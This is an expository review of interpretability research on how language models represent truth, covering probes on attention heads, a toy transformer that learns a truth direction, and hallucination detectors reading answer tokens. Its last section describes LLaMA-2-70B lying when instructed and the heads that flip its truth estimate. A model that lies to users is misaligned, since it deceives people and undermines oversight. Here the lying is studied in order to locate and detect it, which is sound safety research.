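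Attention heads where probes accurately detect truth can also encode other properties of the text. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) used probes to select one set of heads for truth and another for writing style, and the two sets overlapped. Some heads may carry a lot of information about the text, including whether it is true.

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared selecting heads by probe accuracy with selecting them by their effect on the output. The probes read each head at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would answer a maths problem correctly. Probes on most heads could predict this. But shifting the heads with the most accurate probes lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

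Their alternative scores each head by

s = u · (W σ θ)

The part in brackets is the change to the residual stream when that head is shifted by one standard deviation. The vector u points in the direction that favours the first tokens of correct replies. A head with a very accurate probe can still score zero if W maps its signal to a direction that doesn't affect those tokens. Shifting only the highest-scoring heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by an average of 16 points across three models. Shifting random heads gave no reliable benefit.

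These heads influence the output, but they don't necessarily represent correctness. In one model, correct replies tended to start with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The shift made models start with phrases like "To find the total" and work through the problem instead of stating an answer immediately, which is probably why accuracy rose. Experimenters who select heads by their effect still have to find out what those heads contribute.

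Disabling heads or swapping in activations from another prompt gives better evidence than an optimised edit, because it tests how the model uses signals it produces itself. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) used both methods to select heads in the small model Pythia-410M on artificial yes/no problems. Disabling these heads then lowered accuracy on a task in ordinary language more than disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers. Interventions of this kind also support the findings about the True and False heads in Vicuna, the 13 heads in Gemma, and the heads that matter when a model is told to lie.

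A falsehood detector can use any head whose output is informative, whether or not the model itself uses that head. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects the head with the most accurate probe in every layer and averages the probes' scores. Across six models and four benchmarks, this method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with other detectors. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.0072, because the layers' scores largely contain the same information. Since the signal is so widespread, accurate probes alone can't identify the few heads that a model relies on.

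## A one-layer transformer that learns a truth direction

The experiments so far show where researchers can read truth in trained models, but not why a model that only learns to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a transformer small enough to understand completely. The transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and it still develops a truth direction.

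### Training data in which truths occur together

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With countries and capitals, one text could be "France Paris Egypt Cairo". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random, which might give "France Tokyo Egypt Paris". A text therefore mixes a true pair with a false one only when one of the random draws happens to be correct.

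A model that has memorised the capitals can therefore use the first pair to predict the last token. The next token is almost certainly "Cairo" after "France Paris Egypt", but every capital is equally likely after "France Tokyo Egypt". A model that ignored the first pair would have to give "Cairo" a probability of about ρ in both cases.

Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. When a false text ends in a wrong attribute, a model that ignores the first pair loses about 15.6 bits, because it has spread only 1% of its probability over all the random draws. A model that uses the first pair loses 9 bits. False texts are rare, so the average saving is only 0.08 bits per text. With many attributes, the saving approaches

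−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999 and nothing at ρ = 1.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives models the same incentive, and they call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. Joshi, Rando and colleagues had already proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models learn to recognise groups of truthful sources. They trained a small transformer on equations that each began with a token naming the source. Probes that predicted whether the model's answer would be correct transferred better to new operators when the same sources were reliable on all operators. The texts about capitals have no source token, so the model can infer their reliability only from the statements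 they contain.

The direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used a set of articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs instead of 0.044%). But Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the labels for *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to rely only on the text. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place therefore contains a "certain-false" event. The figures show that reports that something didn't happen cluster within articles, which is little evidence that false claims do.

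### How a matching pair cancels

In the simplest version of the model, the activation vector has a separate entry for each token the model reads, each token it might predict and each token position. With three countries, three capitals and three positions, that makes 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 entries. Let e(France) be the vector with a 1 in the input entry for "France" and zeros elsewhere, u(Paris) the corresponding vector for the output entry for "Paris", and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the vectors for the positions. All these vectors are orthogonal.

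Attention is uniform, so the head at position *t* gives equal weight to the first *t* tokens. The model learns only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to that average. Before normalization, the vector at position *t* is

v = e(current token) + p_t + (1/t) · W · (sum of the token and position vectors so far)

Layer normalization then divides v by its length. The logits are the output entries multiplied by the square root of the number of entries, which is √15 here.

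After training, W has roughly this structure for every matching pair, where a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are positive numbers:

W e(France) = −a₁ e(France) + b₁ u(Paris)

W e(Paris) = a₂ e(France) − b₂ u(Paris)

The contribution from "France" promotes the memorised capital and subtracts the country's own embedding. The contribution from "Paris" has the opposite signs. (W also maps the position vectors to terms that favour attributes or subjects in general, which the example below leaves out.)

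Any later token receives the sum of the two contributions. For "France Paris", this is

(a₂ − a₁) e(France) + (b₁ − b₂) u(Paris)

which is zero if a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. For "France Tokyo", it is

−a₁ e(France) + a₂ e(Japan) + b₁ u(Paris) − b₂ u(Tokyo)

These four terms are in four different entries, so nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is larger for the false pair by 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂, which is always positive.

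### An example with three countries

Let all four numbers be 3, and let the third token be "Egypt". The head adds a third of the total, so "Egypt" contributes −e(Egypt) + u(Cairo), which cancels its own embedding. The vectors over "Egypt" are then

- after "France Paris": p₃ + u(Cairo)
- after "France Tokyo": p₃ + u(Cairo) + u(Paris) − u(Tokyo) − e(France) + e(Japan)

| | France Paris Egypt | France Tokyo Egypt |
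|---|---|---|
| Squared length before normalization | 2 | 6 |
| Entry for the position after normalization | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Logit of "Cairo" | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| Probability of "Cairo" | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.05 | 0.38 |

The model is much less confident in "Cairo" after a false pair, for two reasons. First, "Tokyo" doesn't cancel the capital that the model recalled for France, so "Paris" still competes with "Cairo". This alone would reduce the probability of "Cairo" from 0.76 to 0.45 if the logits kept the scale they have after a true pair. Second, normalization divides by a larger number, which moves all the logits closer to zero and lowers the probability further, to 0.38.

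Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the correct attribute leads its closest competitor after a true pair but not after a false one. The probabilities after a false pair are still far from ideal, since each capital should get one third but "Tokyo" gets only 0.02 here.

### Where the truth signal appears

Before normalization, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones in this model. At that stage, the vector over a capital is the sum of one part that depends only on the country and another that depends only on the capital. The vectors for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs must then add up to the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above a cutoff and both false ones below it.

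Normalization breaks this equality because it divides each vector by its own length. The entry for the token position, which was 1 in every case, becomes 1 divided by the length, so that entry alone now separates true from false.

The signal already appears over the first attribute, the earliest token at which the model has processed both halves of the pair. In the example, the squared length of the vector is 2 over "Paris" and 11 over "Tokyo", so the position entries are 0.71 and 0.30. The paper's appendix omits the averaging factor from these lengths, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign. The signal reappears over the second subject, where the model uses it to predict the last token.

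The location of the truth representation changes when the model also learns its embeddings and attention weights. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models with 512 to 4,096 subjects and vectors of 64 to 256 entries. Probes for truth had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.96 at the second subject but only 0.50 to 0.62 at the first attribute. The token after the first attribute is a random subject, so representing truth there doesn't improve the prediction. With only 32 entries, probes performed at chance on both tokens.

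In four of five training runs with three layers, truth did become readable at the first attribute, and a later layer copied it to the second subject. Even in this tiny setting, the token where a probe works best depends on the number of layers and the random starting weights.

### Two phases of learning

The model first learns to predict "Paris" from "France", which makes the vector at "France" approximately e(France) + u(Paris). Because normalization fixes the vector's length, training can then raise the logit of "Paris" either by adding more of u(Paris) or by removing other components. It does both, so W starts to subtract e(France).

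These contributions interfere two tokens later, when the model has to predict "Cairo" and the average still includes u(Paris) and −e(France). In true texts, "Paris" always follows "France", so training can cancel the interference by giving "Paris" the opposite contribution. In a false text, the interference remains and the wrong capital adds more. For a version without position vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce this structure, apart from terms that become negligible when there are many subjects.

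According to this derivation, the truth signal starts as a by-product of removing irrelevant information and can arise without any false texts in training. The simplest model does develop a truth direction when trained only on true texts (ρ = 1). Since the signal can arise without co-occurrence, this result weakens the case that co-occurrence explains truth directions.

Co-occurrence matters more when the model can also learn where to attend. At ρ = 1, the model learns to attend mainly to the current token, which avoids the nuisance but also loses the truth signal. When some texts are false, the first pair helps predict the last token, so attending to it remains useful. The paper's theory doesn't yet explain how training produces the signal in that case.

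The fully trained model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99 learns in two distinct phases. Within the first 1,000 training batches, it memorises the attributes and predicts the correct one with a probability near 1, even in false texts. A probe can separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model becomes less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs.

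A higher share of true texts delays the second phase. Truth still becomes linearly readable at ρ = 0.999 but never does at ρ = 1. The probes always use equal numbers of true and false texts, so a lack of false examples for the probe doesn't cause the delay. The delay is consistent with the shrinking benefit in the formula above, although Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the timing.

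### Tests on natural language and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with MLPs on sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts with false alternatives. Each pair of sentences was either both true or both false. The models again memorised the facts first and later separated true from false, almost perfectly in the last layer. Since each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, the experiment couldn't test whether a single direction separates true from false across different kinds of fact.

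Another experiment tested whether false statements affect the next prediction in Llama-3-8B, which had learned from ordinary text. The model completed sentences about which language someone speaks, after either two true sentences or two false ones. The false sentences lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this drop, but it could also have another explanation, since models imitate other patterns in their prompts.

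They then added three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to every token's activation at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences. The result links the direction to the model's behaviour, but the reservation about large shifts in Marks and Tegmark's experiment also applies here.

The closest test of the learning phases used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. Each prompt contained four statements from CounterFact, and the first three were either all true or all false.

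| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC for true or false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Extra uncertainty is the difference in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It keeps growing after memorisation has slowed, which Ravfogel and colleagues interpret as resembling the second phase. But all three measures start to rise at around step 3,000, so the table shows no period in which the model has memorised the facts but not yet started to separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. The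 probe results are also noisy. The untrained model has an AUROC of 0.383 when it should be about 0.5, so the small changes late in training may mean little.

Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization, the toy model's mechanism, makes truth linearly readable in Pythia. Instead, the signal grew gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one possible way for a truth direction to form, and the Pythia result suggests that it forms differently in large models.

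Large models may not get steadily better at telling true from false during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of OLMo3 labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Performance repeatedly rose and fell during training as the models switched between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true. The test measures outputs, so a truth direction in the activations may have been more stable. Still, a model that has learned to separate true from false may not keep using the distinction.

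### What the toy model leaves out

Falsehoods in the toy data are random, so the correct attribute is the most frequent one, but real misconceptions are often consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability shared between the two. When the errors followed one consistent rule, the share was 48.8%, about what a model would get by copying the frequencies in its training data. With a consistent rule of a different design, the share was 55.6%, so the model still somewhat favoured the correct solution. In the toy model, a misconception more common than the truth would become the memorised attribute, and the "truth" direction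 would mark it as true.

Each subject in the experiments also has only one attribute. In real text, France has a capital, a currency and an official language, and "The currency of France is Paris" is false even though Paris is the capital. If W promoted all of France's attributes at once, "Paris" would cancel only one of them. A larger model has to retrieve the attribute that the sentence is about. Cancellation could give a shared signal for many kinds of fact, because any match shortens the vector, but the experiments didn't test this.

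The toy model's training data doesn't contain "not", so the model can't distinguish truth from association. If "France not Paris" produced the same cancellation as "France Paris", the model would treat a false statement as true, as early-layer probes for plain facts do in Llama-3.1-8B. The toy model may be a better analogy for how a language model matches a city with its country than for how it represents the truth of a whole sentence. It also has no later layers in which to combine that match with "not" or to do arithmetic.

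The toy texts have no punctuation. The three-layer models that copy truth from the first attribute to the next token do something similar to moving it from "Canada" to the full stop, but they use that next token to predict the second attribute. A full stop often comes well before the next claim's attribute, so the toy models' incentive to copy truth doesn't directly explain why larger models would store it at the full stop.

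## Answer tokens in a model's own replies

Most of the experiments so far used statements written by researchers. In this section, the label marks whether the model's own answer is correct, which may depend on a single word far from the final token.

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with and without training to follow instructions, to find out where in a reply the signal is strongest. Their ten datasets include trivia, film roles, arithmetic word problems, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. The models could reply at any length. Many earlier studies had used worked examples to force the answer into the first few tokens, so they did not have to search the reply for it.

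The exact answer tokens are the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they are the tokens of "Hartford".

### How the signal changes over a reply

Orgad and colleagues trained probes at every layer and at each token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The AUROC followed much the same course in nearly all models and datasets:

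1. It is already high at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.
2. It declines as the reply begins.
3. It peaks at the exact answer tokens.
4. It rises again towards the end of the reply, but stays below the peak.

The best layers were usually in the middle or later part of the model.

Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as reflecting the model's general ability to answer the question. It could also contain information about the particular answer, because the models always chose the most likely next token, so the whole reply was already determined when they finished processing the question.

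The size of the peak varies a lot. The table gives the AUROC at four positions, using the best layer for each:

| Model and task | End of question | Last answer token | Token after it | Last token of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
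| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Reading the answer instead of the last token adds 14 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, but only 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same questions and none for Mistral-7B on film roles. In the last row, the end of the question is the best position.

The truth of an answer can often be read about as well from the token after it as from the answer itself. Attention heads can move information about "Hartford" to the comma that follows, much as they move information about "Canada" to the full stop. They could also move the information about "Hartford" to the end of the reply, but by then the model may be processing something unrelated.

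### How to find the answer tokens

The answer tokens must be located in the reply before a probe can read them. Orgad and colleagues used simple rules to find them in tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct up to five times to extract the short answer, and dropped the question if no attempt gave a valid result.

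This procedure uses the reference answer to mark most correct answers and a language model to mark incorrect ones. If the language model tends to include a first name or a title that the reference answer omits, the last marked token will differ systematically between the two groups, and a probe could use that difference. This can't explain the whole gain, because tasks with a fixed set of answers also show one. When Mistral-7B-Instruct judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible labels, the AUROC rose from 0.85 at the last token to 0.93 at the answer.

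A detector in use has no reference answer to search for in a reply. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. This slightly overstates the difficulty, since a language model can extract answers without a reference. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues had each model extract the answers from its own replies, and 95% to 99% of the extractions succeeded. But this requires at least one more language model run for every reply. A detector also can't drop the replies where extraction fails, as an experimenter can, and a reply that makes several claims has no single answer to extract.

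### Positions that are easier to find

Models often give their answer in the first sentence, so Wang and colleagues read the last token of that sentence, which a simple rule can find. This improved every detection method they tried. On trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variance between correct and incorrect answers, divided by the variance within each group, rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185.

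The gain was much larger for Llama than for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the length limit on replies helps explain why. Wang and colleagues cut off replies after 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama often kept writing until it reached the limit, so its "last token" was often just the cutoff point, a weak baseline. The first sentence can also be misleading. When asked whether two people had the same nationality, Llama began with "No" but concluded a few sentences later that the answer was yes, and a probe at the end of the first sentence would miss that reversal.

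A detector can also learn which token to read. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) treats a reply as a bag of tokens with one label, as sAwMIL does for statements. The tokens its detector selected were in or near the exact answer, although nobody had marked the answer for it. On two question sets and two models, the detector did 6% better on average than one that read the first generated token, but only 2% better than one that read the last. The last token seems to retain most of the signal in replies of the length tested.

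Wang and colleagues also tried to choose the layer without comparing probes. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe how the activations vary. This typically peaks in the middle layers and again near the output. They chose the first peak not followed by a sustained rise. On question answering, this was hardly better than choosing the layer where the probe had the lowest validation loss. The average AUROC was 0.725 for both methods in Llama, and in Mistral it was 0.853 using intrinsic dimension and 0.846 using validation loss. The difference was larger on summaries written by Mistral, at 0.771 compared with 0.712.

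### Detecting errors before the answer is complete

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, wanted to detect a likely error early enough to pass the question to a stronger model. Their detector is a small transformer that takes one layer's activations over many tokens, so nobody has to choose a single token to read. It can run on the question alone or on the question and the answer.

Including the answer helped in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.890 for LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.873 to 0.940 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.839 to 0.888 for Gemma-3-4B. Most of the signal was therefore available before the model started writing its answer.

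The team then tested the detector on partial answers. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, because the answers include several steps of reasoning. They trained the detector on complete answers from Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on the first 5% of the tokens, then on increasing shares up to 100%. The AUROC rose steadily by 4.9 points from the first test to the last. This is about the same as the gap between the question-only detector (0.822) and the full-answer detector (0.871), so the first 5% of an answer probably adds very little information beyond the question.

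This steady rise need not conflict with the decline and sharp peak that Orgad and colleagues found, because the two experiments measure different things. A probe on one token can lose a signal that an earlier token still carries, while the *DRIFT* detector has access to all the earlier tokens. Its curve also averages over many replies, so if each reply states its answer at a different point, a sudden jump in each one becomes a gradual slope in the average.

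The best layer again varied between models. On one set of questions, it was about 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, 44% through LLaMA-2-7B and 80% through Gemma-3-4B.

### Does the signal come from the question or from the answer?

A probe at an answer token might detect how well the answer fits the question or something about the answer itself. To separate these possibilities, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two designed for reasoning. The models answered questions from four datasets, and GPT-4o marked the important words in each question and answer. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", for example, these are "capital" and "South Carolina".

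Their main method is attention knockout, which prevents later tokens from drawing on chosen earlier ones. To test a probe at layer *k*, they set the attention weights on the important question words to zero for all later tokens, in every layer up to *k*. The text of the question and answer stays the same. They then compared the probe's prediction with its original one and sorted the answers into two groups:

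- *question-anchored*, if the predicted label changed
- *answer-anchored*, if it stayed the same

The probe's probabilities shifted substantially in the question-anchored group but barely changed at any layer in the answer-anchored group. Probes on the final token, the last answer token and the token before the answer gave similar results.

Luo and colleagues ran two more experiments on the same groups. In one, they replaced the question's subject with one from another question, so that a correct answer no longer fitted. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for the others. In the other experiment, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions again changed a lot for question-anchored answers and little for the others.

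Probes in the answer-anchored group may still be detecting whether the reply is true, even though "Columbia" by itself is neither true nor false, because replies often repeat part of the question. "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia" remains true if someone deletes the question or changes its subject, so a probe that detects truth could give the same result in all three experiments. The probes may also be detecting signs of guessing in the model's wording, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

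### Does the definition create the two groups?

Sorting answers by whether the prediction changed would produce two groups with different average shifts even if reliance on the question varied smoothly across answers. The large difference after attention knockout is therefore partly a result of the sorting.

The definition also makes an answer's class depend on how close the probe's initial probability is to the cutoff, as well as on how much the answer relies on the question. Suppose the knockout lowers the probe's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 for one answer and from 0.95 to 0.55 for another. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first answer counts as question-anchored and the second as answer-anchored, although the second shift is four times as large.

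Luo and colleagues do have one piece of evidence that doesn't use the groups. For each answer, they estimated how much the attention from answer words to question words mattered to the probe:

saliency = |A · ∂L/∂A|

A is the attention weight and L is the probe's loss. The distribution of these values had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, which suggests two kinds of answer.

However, the gradient of the loss also depends on how close the probe's prediction is to the true label. For a logistic probe, the gradient contains the factor p − z, where p is the predicted probability and z is the true label. If z is 1, this factor is −0.01 for a prediction of 0.99 and −0.4 for a prediction of 0.6. The saliency is therefore 40 times smaller for the more confident prediction, even if both predictions rely on the question equally. The peak near zero may simply contain the answers that the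 probe classified correctly and confidently.

The controls with random words are more convincing. For question-anchored answers, replacing random words changed the predicted label much less often than replacing the subject did. If these answers were merely close to the cutoff, almost any disturbance would have changed their label. Blocking attention to random question words also had a similarly small effect in both groups. So the groups differ in how much the probe relies on the important words of the question. Deleting the whole question adds less support, since it removes much the same information as the knockout that defined the groups. None of these tests shows that there are two separate mechanisms rather than a continuous range.

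### Well-known and obscure facts

The models' question-anchored answers were correct more often than their answer-anchored ones. On PopQA, a dataset with many obscure subjects, question-anchored answers also tended to be about better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal comes from the link between question and answer when the model has stored the fact, and from the answer itself when it hasn't.

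The result could also reflect how the probe first classified the answers. If blocking the question usually makes the probe classify an answer as incorrect, only answers it first classified as correct can change label. If the probe is reasonably accurate, those answers are correct more often, and they are probably about better-known subjects. Ruling this out would require comparing the two groups among answers with similar original probe scores. The experiment that replaced the subject is less exposed to this problem because it used only correct answers.

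The distinction does help with detection. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on each group and a third classifier to estimate π, the probability that an answer is question-anchored. The combined prediction is

p = π · p(question probe) + (1 − π) · p(answer probe)

They also tried a version that strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question, depending on π, before the probe reads the activations. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

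| Method | PopQA | Trivia | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary probe | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Two ordinary probes, combined with π | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.712 |
| One probe per group, combined with π | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.746 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.791 |

The second row is a control, and it shows that having two probes accounts for part of the gain but usually not most of it. The adjusted attention has no comparable control. It adds trained parameters to every attention head up to the layer that the probe reads, and these might have helped even without the two groups.

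### Truth, confidence or question difficulty

These probes all predict whether an answer is correct, but they could do so by detecting that the question is easy, that the model is confident or that the answer is true.

A classifier can predict whether a model will answer correctly from the difficulty of the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave questions to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output. Without access to LLaMA-3-8B's activations, the classifier predicted whether LLaMA would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It could do this by learning, for example, that LLaMA does well on yes/no questions or badly on history.

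On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, a probe on LLaMA's activations just before the answer scored 0.888, and the small encoder scored 0.826. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subject areas missing from the training data, the probe's score fell to 0.703 and the encoder's to 0.576. Most of the original performance could therefore have come from the question alone, but LLaMA's activations do contain something more. Because these probes read the activations before the answer, the result matters most for the signal at the end of the question.

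Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's accuracy at the answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each question and had their probe choose the one most likely to be correct. All 30 replies answer the same question, so difficulty can't distinguish between them. The probe's choices were more accurate than the model's usual answer on all three tasks tested, by 30 to 40 points in some categories where the model had no preference for the correct answer. Some of these categories exaggerate the benefit over a majority vote, because they include only cases where the model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, which makes the majority vote wrong by definition. Choosing a reply at random is the fairer comparison there.

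Confidence is harder to rule out. In the two models without instruction training, the lowest probability the model gave to any exact answer token predicted correctness on trivia as well as the probe did. The AUROCs were 0.85 for this probability and 0.84 for the probe in Mistral-7B, and 0.82 for both in Llama-3-8B. On arithmetic, the probe did much better than this probability, with 0.96 in both models compared with 0.84 and 0.78. On trivia in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe also had a clear lead over the best method based on the output, which reached 0.75.

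Transfer between tasks also suggests that the probes detect the model's confidence. Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset usually had some success on others, but rarely did better than a method based only on the model's logits, except between tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and film roles. Bhatnagar and colleagues report strong transfer between their four question sets, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.93 when the detector had both question and answer. But all four sets consist mainly of questions that a model answers from memory, so this is roughly the same as the transfer between similar tasks that Orgad and colleagues found.

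If probes mostly detect confidence, they should have trouble with errors that a model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different kinds of error on trivia questions. The probes recognised questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. Consistent errors were easier to recognise on arithmetic, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.91.

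In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which also gives the right answer when the question is where he studied. To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

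Probes that separated correct answers from unassociated errors had an AUROC of 0.93 in LLaMA-3-8B and 0.92 in Mistral-7B. For associated errors, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. This result may also be circular, because unassociated errors are defined as those where the subject had less influence, and a probe may simply detect that. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition builds in the differences in attention. They therefore also corrupted the activations over the subject and over the last token, and found that both mattered as much for associated errors as for correct answers.

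The lower figures are more informative because associated errors, by definition, depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe can't separate the two by detecting recall alone. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the probes may be detecting a weak signal of truth. It may also underestimate that signal, because these probes read only the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues found the best signal in earlier layers and at the answer tokens. Nobody has yet reported how well a probe at the exact answer tokens in the middle layers separates associated errors from correct answers.

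Bhatnagar and colleagues accept a similar limit for *DRIFT*. They say it detects uncertainty, so it can't catch reasoning mistakes or errors learned from incorrect training data. This limit matters most for popular subjects. In the data from Cheang and colleagues, associated errors made up about 1% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors on the least-known subjects but about 29% on the best-known ones.

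## What changes across layers when a model is told to lie

The easiest way to study lying is to instruct a model to lie about simple facts. The researcher then knows both the true answer and the one the model was told to give, and can compare the model's activations with and without the instruction.

### Probes that reverse in LLaMA-2-70B

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, looked for the layers that matter for lying in LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They kept only those of Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements that a smaller LLaMA-2 model answered correctly with over 85% probability, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. An instruction at the start of the conversation (the system prompt) asked for either honest or wrong answers. They also wrote the start of the reply, such as "Oh that's an easy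 one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token would be "True" or "False".

With the best prompts, accuracy was over 95% in the honest condition and under 5% in the lying one. To score under 5% on true/false questions, a model has to tell true from false about as well as one that scores over 95%.

Campbell and colleagues then trained probes on each head's output at the last token, with the truth of the statement as the label. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were up to 90% accurate on lying runs. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracy as low as 10%. The weights of probes trained on lying runs pointed in almost the opposite direction to the weights of those trained on honest runs. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the estimate in layers 19 to 23.

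To test whether these layers affect the answer, they copied head outputs from the honest run into the lying run over the last 25 tokens. Copying all heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time on 50 statements and found that only 46 of the 320 heads in these layers contributed. Copying just those 46 worked better than copying all 320, perhaps because some of the others push the wrong way:

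| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts (used to choose the heads) | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% |

The heads work on topics that were not used to choose them, but on the last two topics the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

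The effect also depends on how many tokens the patch covers. On scientific facts, copying the 46 heads' outputs at only the last token gave 8.8% accuracy. Covering the last 5 or 10 tokens gave 35.2%, the last 15 gave 70.4%, and the last 25 gave 83.0%. The prewritten start of the reply is about a dozen tokens long, so the jump between 10 and 15 tokens falls roughly at the boundary between the user's message and the reply.

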